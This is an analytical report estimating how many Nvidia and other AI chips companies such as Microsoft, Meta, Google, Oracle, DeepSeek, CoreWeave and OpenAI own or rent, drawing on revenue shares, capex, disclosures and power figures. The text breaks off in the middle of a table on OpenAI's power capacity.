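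Nvidia's statements limit only the total, so Epoch AI had to decide how to divide the missing percentage points among the buyers. Amazon and Google could each have scaled back their Nvidia purchases in 2025 as they made more of their own chips, with Microsoft, Meta and Oracle taking up the difference. Epoch AI thinks a large cut is unlikely, based on press reports about orders. In January 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. An order of that size would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year, before counting any Hoppers or later Blackwell models. Some of those orders were delayed or cancelled because racks overheated, so a buyer's share could be slightly below 5 percent, but a share well below that is hard to reconcile with the reports.

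Epoch AI's earlier analysis better reflects the uncertainty in such shares. It put the largest customer at 12 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which implies that one company bought between 360,000 and 750,000 of the roughly 3 million H100e sold from 2022 to mid-2024.

### Checking the shares against capital expenditure

A company's spending on Nvidia's chips can't exceed its total capital expenditure. This check works best for Microsoft and Meta, because both rely on Nvidia for most of their AI computing. Meta reported capital expenditure of $72.2 billion for 2025, and Microsoft spent about $110 billion.

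Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 was around $200 billion. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, it would have paid Nvidia $22 billion, or 30 percent of its capex. That is about the same ratio as in 2024, and in Epoch AI's more exact calculation it falls slightly. Meta's capex in 2024 was between $35 billion and $40 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta plans $60-65bn capex on AI data center boom*. A flat or falling ratio would be strange because capex roughly doubled in 2025, mainly because of AI. At 13 percent, Meta would have paid $26 billion, or 36 percent of its capex, so the ratio would rise as expected. Microsoft's 21 percent comes to $42 billion, or 38 percent of its capex.

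This is Epoch AI's main reason for raising Meta's share, but it isn't a strong one, because Meta also buys AMD chips and was constructing buildings for later years. Its spending on Nvidia could therefore have grown more slowly than its total capex. Epoch AI also built a second model that estimates each company's Nvidia purchases from its capex, without using the analysts' shares. That model gives about 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft in 2025, both below the shares Epoch AI adopted. Epoch AI considers these results consistent with the others. For Meta, the two-point gap is worth about $4 billion, or up to 100,000 Blackwell chips.

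Capex is less useful for Amazon and Google. A large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta, but it paid $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs alone and several times that for the data centers around them. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, but these figures don't show how much less.

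Oracle needs separate treatment because Epoch AI found only one analyst estimate for it, Omdia's count. Oracle's capex rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, half of Meta's. That ratio alone would put Oracle at around 6 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch AI's estimate is a little higher because Oracle leases its buildings and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex pays for equipment.

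A share of 7 to 8 percent means Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About 250,000 were running by September at its largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Oracle had other large customers, including ByteDance, so it seems about right that half of its purchases went to Abilene.

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for the Abilene project, or $100,000 per chip. Complete GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, so the chips should have cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may have included more chips or other equipment. An analyst who divided the $40 billion by a normal price per chip would have counted about twice as many chips as Oracle reportedly planned to buy.

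### Correcting for bulk discounts

If large buyers pay less per chip, a company with 21 percent of the revenue has more than 21 percent of the chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than neoclouds do. Epoch AI treats the neoclouds' price as the full price, p, and calls the discount d. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of all chips, the average price across the market is

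h × p × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p × (1 − h×d)

The revenue method divides everyone's spending by this average, but a hyperscaler pays only p × (1 − d). Its true count is higher by the ratio of the two prices:

(1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 0.5, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026 for a discount d of 5 percent and 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056 for a discount of 10 percent. Microsoft's 21 percent of the revenue therefore becomes 21.5 to 22.2 percent of the chips. Dividing by (1 − d) alone would overcorrect, giving factors of 1.053 to 1.111, because the average price already reflects the hyperscalers' discount.

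The value of 0.5 for h comes from shares of revenue, although the formula needs a share of chips. The difference hardly matters, because if hyperscalers account for half the revenue and get a 10 percent discount, they buy 52.6 percent of the chips, and the factor changes from 1.056 to 1.053.

The correction is small compared with the disagreement over how many chips Nvidia sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024. If that total excludes the H20, Microsoft's 21 percent share is 567,000 chips, and the discount raises it to between 582,000 and 599,000. Omdia counted 485,000 for Microsoft. Most of the difference from Omdia's count comes from Epoch AI's larger total, and the discount accounts for 15,000 to 32,000 chips.

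### What Meta said it would have

Few companies publish anything that could test these splits. Meta came closest in January 2024, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Instagram that it was building infrastructure "including 350,000 H100s by the end of this year". Counting other GPUs, he put the total at almost 600,000 H100 equivalents. Tom's Hardware quotes the post in *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*.

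The post could describe either what Meta would have by December or what it would buy during the year. Zuckerberg was clearer on the earnings call that followed, saying that "by the end of this year we'll have about 350k H100s" (Meta, 2024). In March, an engineering post by Meta (2024) described a build-out that "will include" 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Both statements describe the total Meta would have, which includes the chips it bought in 2023.

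Some readers still took the number to mean purchases. ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters used to train its Llama 3* reported that Meta would acquire 350,000 H100s. Epoch AI similarly writes in its Chip Owners methodology that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024. It divides this by its total of 2.7 million to get a share of 12.5 percent, somewhat above the 11 percent it had taken from the analysts.

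To calculate Meta's purchases from its stock, an analyst has to subtract the chips it already had. Omdia's estimate for 2023 was about 150,000, which may be too high because its allocations for that autumn left no chips for other buyers. Taking 11 percent of the roughly 890,000 H100s that Epoch AI estimates for 2023 gives about 100,000.

| Reading of the 350,000 | H100s Meta had to buy in 2024 | Omdia's 224,000 in comparison | Share of 2.7 million Hoppers |
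|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, with 150,000 bought in 2023 | 200,000 | 12% more | 7% |
| Stock, with 100,000 bought in 2023 | 250,000 | 10% fewer | 9% |
| Purchases in 2024 | 350,000 | 36% fewer | 13% |

The better-supported reading fits Omdia's count well but weakens Epoch AI's test. Under it, the plan would suggest that 11 percent was a bit too high for Meta in 2024, rather than too low. The comparison isn't exact, since Omdia and Epoch AI count all Hoppers and Meta's 350,000 covers only H100s. If Meta also bought many H200s, its Hopper purchases were larger than the table suggests.

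Omdia's counts also come close to Meta's larger figure of "almost 600,000". Omdia estimated that Meta bought 150,000 Nvidia chips in 2023 and 224,000 in 2024, for a total of 374,000. It also estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI puts all of Meta's AMD chips at the end of that year at about 220,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's figure to the Nvidia total gives 594,000, though this leaves out older chips such as the A100s in Meta's 2022 research cluster.

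Epoch AI's own estimate for Meta is higher, with a median of 829,000 H100e owned at the end of 2024 and a 90% interval of 658,000 to 1.05 million. Even the bottom of the interval is above Meta's forecast. That forecast included GPUs from other makers, so it should be compared with this estimate of the whole fleet. Epoch AI instead notes that the forecast equals its figure for Nvidia chips alone, about 600,000 H100e. Part of the gap may come from the delay between buying chips and installing them. Epoch AI estimates that 562,000 H100e of Meta's fleet were running at that point, which would fit the forecast if Meta was counting only installed chips. Meta may also have bought more than it had planned, or converted its other GPUs to H100 equivalents differently.

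Meta never confirmed that it reached either number. By November 2024, a month before the plan's deadline, Lockwood's reference page on the company already listed the 350,000 H100s as chips that Meta had. In August 2025, a slide in *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025) gave a total of over 600,000 H100 equivalents for the company's Nvidia GPUs alone. Bland works at Meta, but the slide cites the March 2024 engineering post, so the number may just repeat the plan. Even if the number was new, it described the fleet eight months after the deadline.

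If Meta did meet its plan, Omdia's count for Meta was probably within 10 to 15 percent of the actual number. But Zuckerberg's target had been public for eleven months when Omdia published its counts, and an analyst estimating Meta's purchases would have known it, so the agreement may not be independent. A good count for Meta also doesn't show that Omdia's count of 485,000 for Microsoft was accurate, since Microsoft had no public target.

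Meta's next target is even less useful as a test. In January 2025 the company said it expected to have more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that it owned 2.31 million H100e by then, of which 1.72 million were running. That works out to 1.8 H100e per GPU using the owned total or 1.3 using the running total, and a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells could produce either ratio.

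### From company to lab

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five hyperscalers own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Google owns the most, although Omdia counted fewer Nvidia chips for Google than for Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. TPUs provide three-quarters of Google's compute. Epoch AI can't assign some Nvidia chips to a named owner, but the larger difficulty in estimating a rival lab's compute is that Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide theirs internally.

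Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's division for advanced AI models and basic research. Meta also needs chips for its recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025. It assigns 52% of that to the lab and adds a small amount of rented capacity. Its median estimate for the lab is about 1 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

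The 52 percent rests on thin evidence. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated from its models that the lab got about half of the compute Meta added that year. Lockwood lists a disclosure by Meta that recommendation models used half of its GPU infrastructure as of 2024. Epoch AI itself calls its range for the split "pretty rough".

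SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* quotes Meta's earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, on which the company said that the majority of its capex supported the core business. This doesn't show that recommenders got most of the AI chips, because core capex also pays for things that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 70 percent of Meta's capex went to AI and 51 percent to the core business. The 30 percent that wasn't for AI would all count as core, leaving 21 percent for recommenders and 49 percent for the lab, so the lab would get 70 percent of the AI spending. Meta gave neither percentage, so the lab's share could be well above or below half.

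The size of Meta's training clusters is firmer evidence because it sets a minimum. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighboring data centers to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the lab's compute at the end of 2024 at 248,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 124,000 to 480,000. If the cluster was running by then and the lab had all of it, the lowest values in that interval are too low, but the cluster's size doesn't set an upper limit.

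Google DeepMind's interval, 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, is wide for the same reason. Epoch AI argues that Google's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than half of the cloud division's roughly 2 million H100e, because Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used fewer than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. For the half of Google's compute outside the cloud division, one clue is an accounting line called "Alphabet-level activities", which mainly covers shared AI research. This spending was $16.8 billion in 2025 and had reached a rate of $17 billion to $22 billion a year by December. If half of that paid for compute, at a little under $8,700 per H100e per year, DeepMind's research alone would have used more than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks this may be too high, and nobody outside Google knows whether half is the right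 fraction.

SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training took 40 percent of Google's compute is hard to reconcile with these guesses. If half of Google's compute serves the cloud business and another 40 percent goes to DeepMind's training, only 10 percent is left for advertising, search, every other internal use and the consumer versions of Google's AI models. Either the estimate is too high or SemiAnalysis measures Google's compute differently.

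The table uses Epoch AI's published inputs to show how much of the uncertainty comes from how the chips were split among buyers. One column holds the lab's share at its median and varies the running fleet across its 90% interval. The other holds the fleet at its median and varies the share across its 90% interval. Meta's figures exclude rented capacity.

| Lab, end of 2025 | Only the company's fleet uncertain | Only the lab's share uncertain |
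|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.2–2.1 million H100e | 1.1–2.3 million H100e |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.7–1.2 million H100e | 0.6–1.4 million H100e |

For both labs, the guess about the lab's share of its company's chips adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the count of those chips does, and for Meta the difference is considerable. Even one sentence from either company about how it divides its chips would help more than better chip counts.

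xAI shows how much easier the job is when a lab has most of its owner's chips to itself. At the end of 2025 its models ran mainly in two data centers near Memphis whose chip counts xAI had largely made public. Epoch AI puts its compute at 635,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The top of that interval is 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's lab.

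Tesla went further, reporting in a 2025 investor presentation that it had a total of 120,000 H100 equivalents of AI training capacity at the end of September. Outsiders can use that figure without estimating a price, market share or internal split. It is slightly ambiguous, because Tesla didn't explain how it converted its chips to H100 equivalents, and the total leaves out the computers in its cars, which do most of the computing needed to run its models.

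Omdia's count of 200,000 Hoppers for xAI and Tesla together in 2024 also seems low given Tesla's figure. xAI's first Memphis data center alone had 200,000 Hoppers by about February 2025, and xAI must have bought most of them in 2024, which leaves few for Tesla. Tesla may have bought most of its chips in other years, or Omdia may have missed purchases late in 2024.

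## January 2025: the dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't check its chip purchases against its capital spending. American export rules also give the company and its suppliers a reason not to disclose some of its hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. The fund put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop, and the two companies share chips.

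In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors sold Nvidia's shares after noticing how little DeepSeek said it had spent on training V3, the model R1 was built on. Within days people were arguing over whether DeepSeek had about 2,000 advanced chips or 50,000.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

The smaller number comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek priced each hour at an assumed rental rate of $2:

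2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek probably didn't rent the chips, and buying 2,048 of them at about $30,000 each would have cost $61 million. The $5.576 million figure also leaves out the cost of earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek pointed out.

Outsiders can check whether the GPU-hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, a word or piece of a word, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

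6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia rates the H800 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip running at 35 percent of that speed, a common assumption for large training runs, would need 2.64 million hours. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million for pre-training, the main stage. The 35 percent assumption is too rough to expect such a close match, but the calculation does show that DeepSeek didn't need a much larger cluster. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) used the same formula and arrived at 2,000 to 2,500 chips. Anyone can verify the parameter count because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count comes only from the company.

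DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no computing time. The peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September did. According to the cost appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 H800s ran for 198 hours to train an experimental version called R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

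At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $294,000, the figure newspapers reported as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for V3.

### Two claims of 50,000

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of export controls. Elon Musk replied, "Obviously." Neither man offered evidence in these remarks, which Fortune (2025) quotes.

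On 31 January, SemiAnalysis published its own estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It estimated that DeepSeek could use about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, but warned that they were not all H100s. The total included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis said that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's full breakdown, which also includes 10,000 older A100s.

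Converting that breakdown into H100 equivalents shows how far apart the two claims were. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.15 of an H100, and the A100 at 624 trillion, which is 0.32 of an H100.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's count | H100e | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | legal until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | legal until October 2023 |
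| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | banned since autumn 2022 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | legal in January 2025 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

The 50,000 Hoppers come to 24,500 H100e, about half of what Wang claimed. Wang's claim also implies more smuggling, since it would mean DeepSeek had obtained 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 such chips, which it thought came from the gray market. heise online suggests that Wang may have mistaken a count of all Hoppers for a count of H100s. Wang spoke before SemiAnalysis published this post, so he would have needed to hear the number earlier, which is possible because the firm had been writing about DeepSeek for months.

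SemiAnalysis offered more detail than Wang but little evidence that readers could check. Patel and colleagues introduced the count with "we believe" and referred readers to the firm's paid model of chip shipments for the supporting analysis. They also mentioned DeepSeek's job advertisements, which promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs. That fits their count but would also fit a much smaller fleet built around the 10,000 A100s. A University of Virginia paper, NSDPI (2025), called the reports of 50,000 Hoppers unsubstantiated and said the number of H800s High-Flyer had bought was unknown.

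SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost a total of $1.6 billion. The firm most likely multiplied its chip count by a price, so the figure probably isn't independent evidence of the count. OODA Loop summarized the same post with a figure of $1.3 billion and the same 50,000 Hoppers, so SemiAnalysis apparently raised the cost without changing the count. The $1.6 billion estimate is nearly four times the $420 million that High-Flyer is known to have invested, but both figures could be right, because $420 million is a minimum and High-Flyer may have bought many of the chips for itself.

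### From one training run to a fleet

The 2,048 chips and the 50,000 are compatible because they measure different things. V3's training run would have occupied

2,048 ÷ 50,000 = 4.1 percent

of a 50,000-chip fleet, for

2.788 million ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

Working together, 50,000 H800s would have delivered the run's GPU-hours in 2.3 days. SemiAnalysis's mix of 50,000 Hoppers, which included many slower H20s, would have needed about 4.7 days at rated speeds. R1 would have used even less, about 1 percent of the fleet for 12 days.

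A training run therefore sets only a minimum for the developer's fleet. To get from the run to an estimate of the whole, an analyst needs to know what share of the developer's computing the run used:

chips in use = GPU-hours of the run ÷ the run's share of all computing ÷ hours in the period

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, writes that the final run may account for one-fifth or less of the computing used to develop a large model. With one-fifth and a period of one year, the formula gives DeepSeek an average of 1,600 busy chips, fewer than the run itself used while it lasted. With one-twentieth, it gives 6,400. For 50,000 chips to have been busy all year, the run would have to have been only 0.6 percent of the total. That share would be small if the chips were used only for research, but DeepSeek and High-Flyer also used them for trading and for answering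 users' requests. By late January 2025, DeepSeek had more daily traffic than Claude or Gemini, according to Patel and colleagues, and nobody outside the company knew how many chips it needed to handle that traffic.

The answer also depends on whether an analyst counts only the chips DeepSeek owned or all the chips it could use. High-Flyer bought the 10,000 A100s before the export ban. DeepSeek had said it had access to them, according to another Fortune (2025) article, but it did not acknowledge owning any A100s until the *Nature* supplement. Before then, a count of only the chips DeepSeek owned could have left out all 10,000. Rented chips probably mattered less in early 2025, because DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers.

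### What has come out since

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. In a committee release, its Democrats said DeepSeek had reportedly used "over 60,000 Nvidia chips." Claims Journal (2025) traces that figure to SemiAnalysis, not to an investigation by the committee. It is the sum of the 50,000 Hoppers and the 10,000 A100s, so it doesn't independently confirm either number.

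The committee later obtained internal records from Nvidia, whose engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. A letter from the committee's chairman (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes an Nvidia document that puts V3's training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Nvidia knew DeepSeek's work well enough to have noticed a badly wrong number, but its staff probably copied the quoted sentence, which appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report.

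The 10,000 H100s remain in dispute. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, bought after the export ban, but they gave no number and published no proof. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. CTV News carried both statements. Nvidia has an interest in the answer and may not know where all its chips end up. The *Nature* supplement doesn't settle the question, because it covers only the chips DeepSeek used for R1.

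Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek left the computing time out of the first R1 paper because it would have shown that the company had more GPUs than it let on. The figure DeepSeek eventually published, 512 chips for less than two weeks, does not show this, but it leaves out failed experiments and outsiders can't verify it.

The evidence that DeepSeek used banned chips is stronger for its next generation of models. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that the company was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the story relied on unnamed sources who described smugglers dismantling servers in foreign data centers and shipping them to China. The Decoder reported that Nvidia said it had no evidence of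 such "phantom data centers." In February 2026, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but declined to explain how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

The first public technical evidence came in November 2026. Developers start training by filling a model with random numbers, and the way a chip generates those numbers depends on its design. Unemployment Labs found traces of the starting numbers in published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. The method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. It matched V3 to a Hopper chip and the two V4 models, released in April 2026, to Blackwell chips.

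The result for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's account but can't settle the argument over H100s, because the H800 and the H100 leave the same traces. The result for V4 strongly supports the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, though it doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The Information's sources described the smuggling of eight-chip servers, which would suit the smaller model, V4-Flash, whose traces match the B200 or B300. But the traces of the larger V4-Pro match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly sells in large racks, so DeepSeek may have had a second source, such as a data center abroad.

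Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000, and that training V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500. These figures fit The Information's "several thousand." But like the figure of 2,048 H800s, they cover only the chips used for training runs, not DeepSeek's whole fleet.

### The founder's own figure

The only total attributed to DeepSeek itself comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors, which spread through Chinese chat groups in July 2026. The file dated the meeting to 20 May. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 "H" cards, presumably H100s or similar chips. Huxiu published the text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) and warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and an AI system edited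 it, so the numbers could contain errors.

The meeting almost certainly took place. Zhang quotes Liang from minutes seen by the news outlet Yicai (*DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). Fan and Li (2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral (*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Neither report confirms the 20,000 figure.

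If the number is right, DeepSeek had less computing power in May 2026 than SemiAnalysis had estimated for it and High-Flyer sixteen months earlier. The Serbian site Naslovi.net reported in *DeepSeek* (2026) that most of the 20,000 had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100e at the start of spring. That would have been enough for V4-Pro's cluster (roughly 5,000 to 6,300 H100e on the central estimate), but it is less than half of the H800s and H100s that SemiAnalysis counted.

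Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips, or the older A100s and slow H20s. He also had reasons to give a low number, since he was asking investors for money to buy more computing power and was unlikely to tell them about any smuggled chips. Or SemiAnalysis's estimate may have been too high. Its count of 50,000 Hoppers can't be confirmed or refuted without a breakdown from DeepSeek. Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s is much harder to defend. No public evidence has emerged for that many, and the claim implies about twice as much computing power as SemiAnalysis's estimate and two and a half times as much as Liang's.

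DeepSeek's fleet is also becoming less dependent on Nvidia. In the transcript, Liang equated an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators with 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. That would be roughly 10,000 H100e, half of his total if that total includes them. Cunningham considers the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models but estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as a Huawei chip at training large ones.

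In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described plans for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators, which would not appear in Nvidia's sales. By Liang's ratio, those chips would add about 100,000 H100 equivalents, five times the fleet he described in May.

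## 2025: turning cloud contracts and power figures into chips

The argument over DeepSeek lasted so long because outsiders had few records to check. More records exist for the large American developers, which rent many of their chips from companies that publish accounts. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta signed cloud contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI also disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts. Analysts can convert these figures into chips, but they have to estimate several numbers that the companies don't disclose.

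### From contract value to chips

A cloud company that announces a contract usually gives its total value and its end date, and sometimes the megawatts or the number of chips. The basic conversion is

chips = contract value ÷ years ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ price per chip-hour

The price per chip-hour is rarely public. Announcements also tend to omit when the first chips will start running, how fast the rest will follow and whether the customer can cancel.

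Meta's contract with CoreWeave shows how much the start date matters. It is worth $14.2 billion and runs from autumn 2025 to the end of 2031, which averages about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid about $1.34 an hour per H100e on its cloud contracts. At that price, Meta could rent 196,000 H100e for $2.3 billion a year.

Meta was renting far fewer than that in early 2026. CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion in the first quarter. Its two largest customers paid 45 and 20 percent of that, and no other customer paid more than 10 percent. Epoch AI is almost certain that the top two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million in the quarter, or $800 million a year, enough to rent 68,000 H100e. Even if Meta was the 20 percent customer, it was paying $1.6 billion a year, still well below the average.

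A slow start also makes the average too low for later years. If Meta paid $400 million up to the middle of 2026, it would owe the remaining $13.8 billion over five and a half years, or $2.5 billion a year. Dividing the contract's value by its term therefore greatly overstates the early fleet and slightly understates the later one.

Counting Meta's cloud contracts in full before the chips were running would have greatly overstated its AI lab's compute. Meta had also reportedly agreed to pay Google $10 billion over six years, Nebius, another neocloud, $3 billion over five years, and Oracle about $20 billion over an unknown period. With the CoreWeave deal, these contracts average $7 billion to $8 billion a year, enough to rent around 640,000 H100e. Epoch AI assigns the lab 892,000 H100e of Meta's own chips at the end of 2025, so counting the contracts in full would have raised the lab's total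 by about 70 percent. Epoch AI assumed a 25 percent chance that none of the rented chips were running yet. Its median estimate for the rented chips is 91,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of zero to 279,000.

### CoreWeave's chips and megawatts

CoreWeave is a good test of converting power into chips because it has published both figures. In the prospectus it filed in March 2025, it gave these totals:

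| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, so each new chip accounted for

290 million watts ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts

Using only the year's additions excludes CoreWeave's older chips from the calculation. At the end of 2022, its fleet averaged only 588 watts per GPU because it included graphics cards and other low-power models. The H100s and H200s that CoreWeave added in 2024 draw the same power as each other.

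The result is very close to the 1,453 watts that Epoch AI calculates from server specifications. CoreWeave's figures look rounded, though. If it rounded each to the nearest 10 MW, the true addition was between 280 and 300 MW, or 1,421 to 1,523 watts per chip. The match supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power. If the 290 MW had included cooling and other facility loads, each chip's share of the IT power would have been at most about 1,340 watts, too little for an H100 server and its networking.

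For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity each quarter but no chip counts. Capacity rose to 420 MW in the first quarter, then to 470, 590 and 850 MW, an increase of 490 MW over the year. Most of the new chips were Blackwells, and Epoch AI estimates that a B200 uses 2,080 watts and a B300 uses 2,258. It arrives at about 247,000 new chips, which supply roughly 532,000 H100e. An analyst who assumed that CoreWeave was still installing H100s, at 1,472 watts each, would have counted 333,000 chips, about a third too many, and missed more than a third of the new compute.

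Epoch AI doesn't know which chips CoreWeave installed in each quarter, so it assumes the same mix that Nvidia was selling, excluding the models made for China. It divides the new megawatts among the models by how much power each model's chips draw in total, rather than by the number of chips. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and B200s, the B200s would take 59 percent of the new power.

The mix also depends on the deployment lag. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter in the first half of 2025, because CoreWeave told investors that about three months passed between buying chips and earning money from them. For the last quarter it assumes about five weeks, because CoreWeave said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Waiting would also have been expensive, since the 260 MW CoreWeave added that quarter could hold about 125,000 B200s,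 worth $4 billion to $5 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 each.

Adding the 2025 chips to the earlier ones gives a fleet of 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

Epoch AI checks this estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes Hoppers rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, customers used 80% of the available hours, and new chips came online evenly through each quarter. The model gives revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, with a 90% interval of $4.65 billion to $5.23 billion. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion, about 3% more.

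That is a weaker test of the 2025 chips than it looks. Most of the modeled revenue comes from the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed:

250,000 × $2 × 8,760 × 0.8 = $3.5 billion

Chips added in the last quarter made up more than half of the year's additions by power, but they were online for only half a quarter on average and brought in about $330 million in the model. A 30 percent error in Epoch AI's count of these chips would therefore change modeled revenue by about $100 million, or 2 percent. The assumed utilization matters more. Raising it from 80 to 83 percent would close the gap with actual revenue, and raising it to 90 percent would increase modeled revenue to $5.5 billion.

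Epoch AI's second check uses the Stargate campus in Abilene, which it estimates has 510,000 H100e and 590 MW of IT power, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would supply 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below the main estimate. The main estimate therefore gives CoreWeave more compute per megawatt than Abilene, when its chips should have given it clearly less. Abilene has Blackwells, which supply about 1,210 H100e per megawatt by Epoch AI's figures, while about half of CoreWeave's chips were Hoppers, which supply about 690. Perhaps some of Abilene's power was not yet in use.

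### OpenAI's compute from its power

OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and it estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. It did not say which chips it used or exactly what the gigawatts measured. Epoch AI first adjusts the 2025 figure for what OpenAI may have meant:

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated power | 1,900 MW | |
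| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | no change | −34 to +34 MW |
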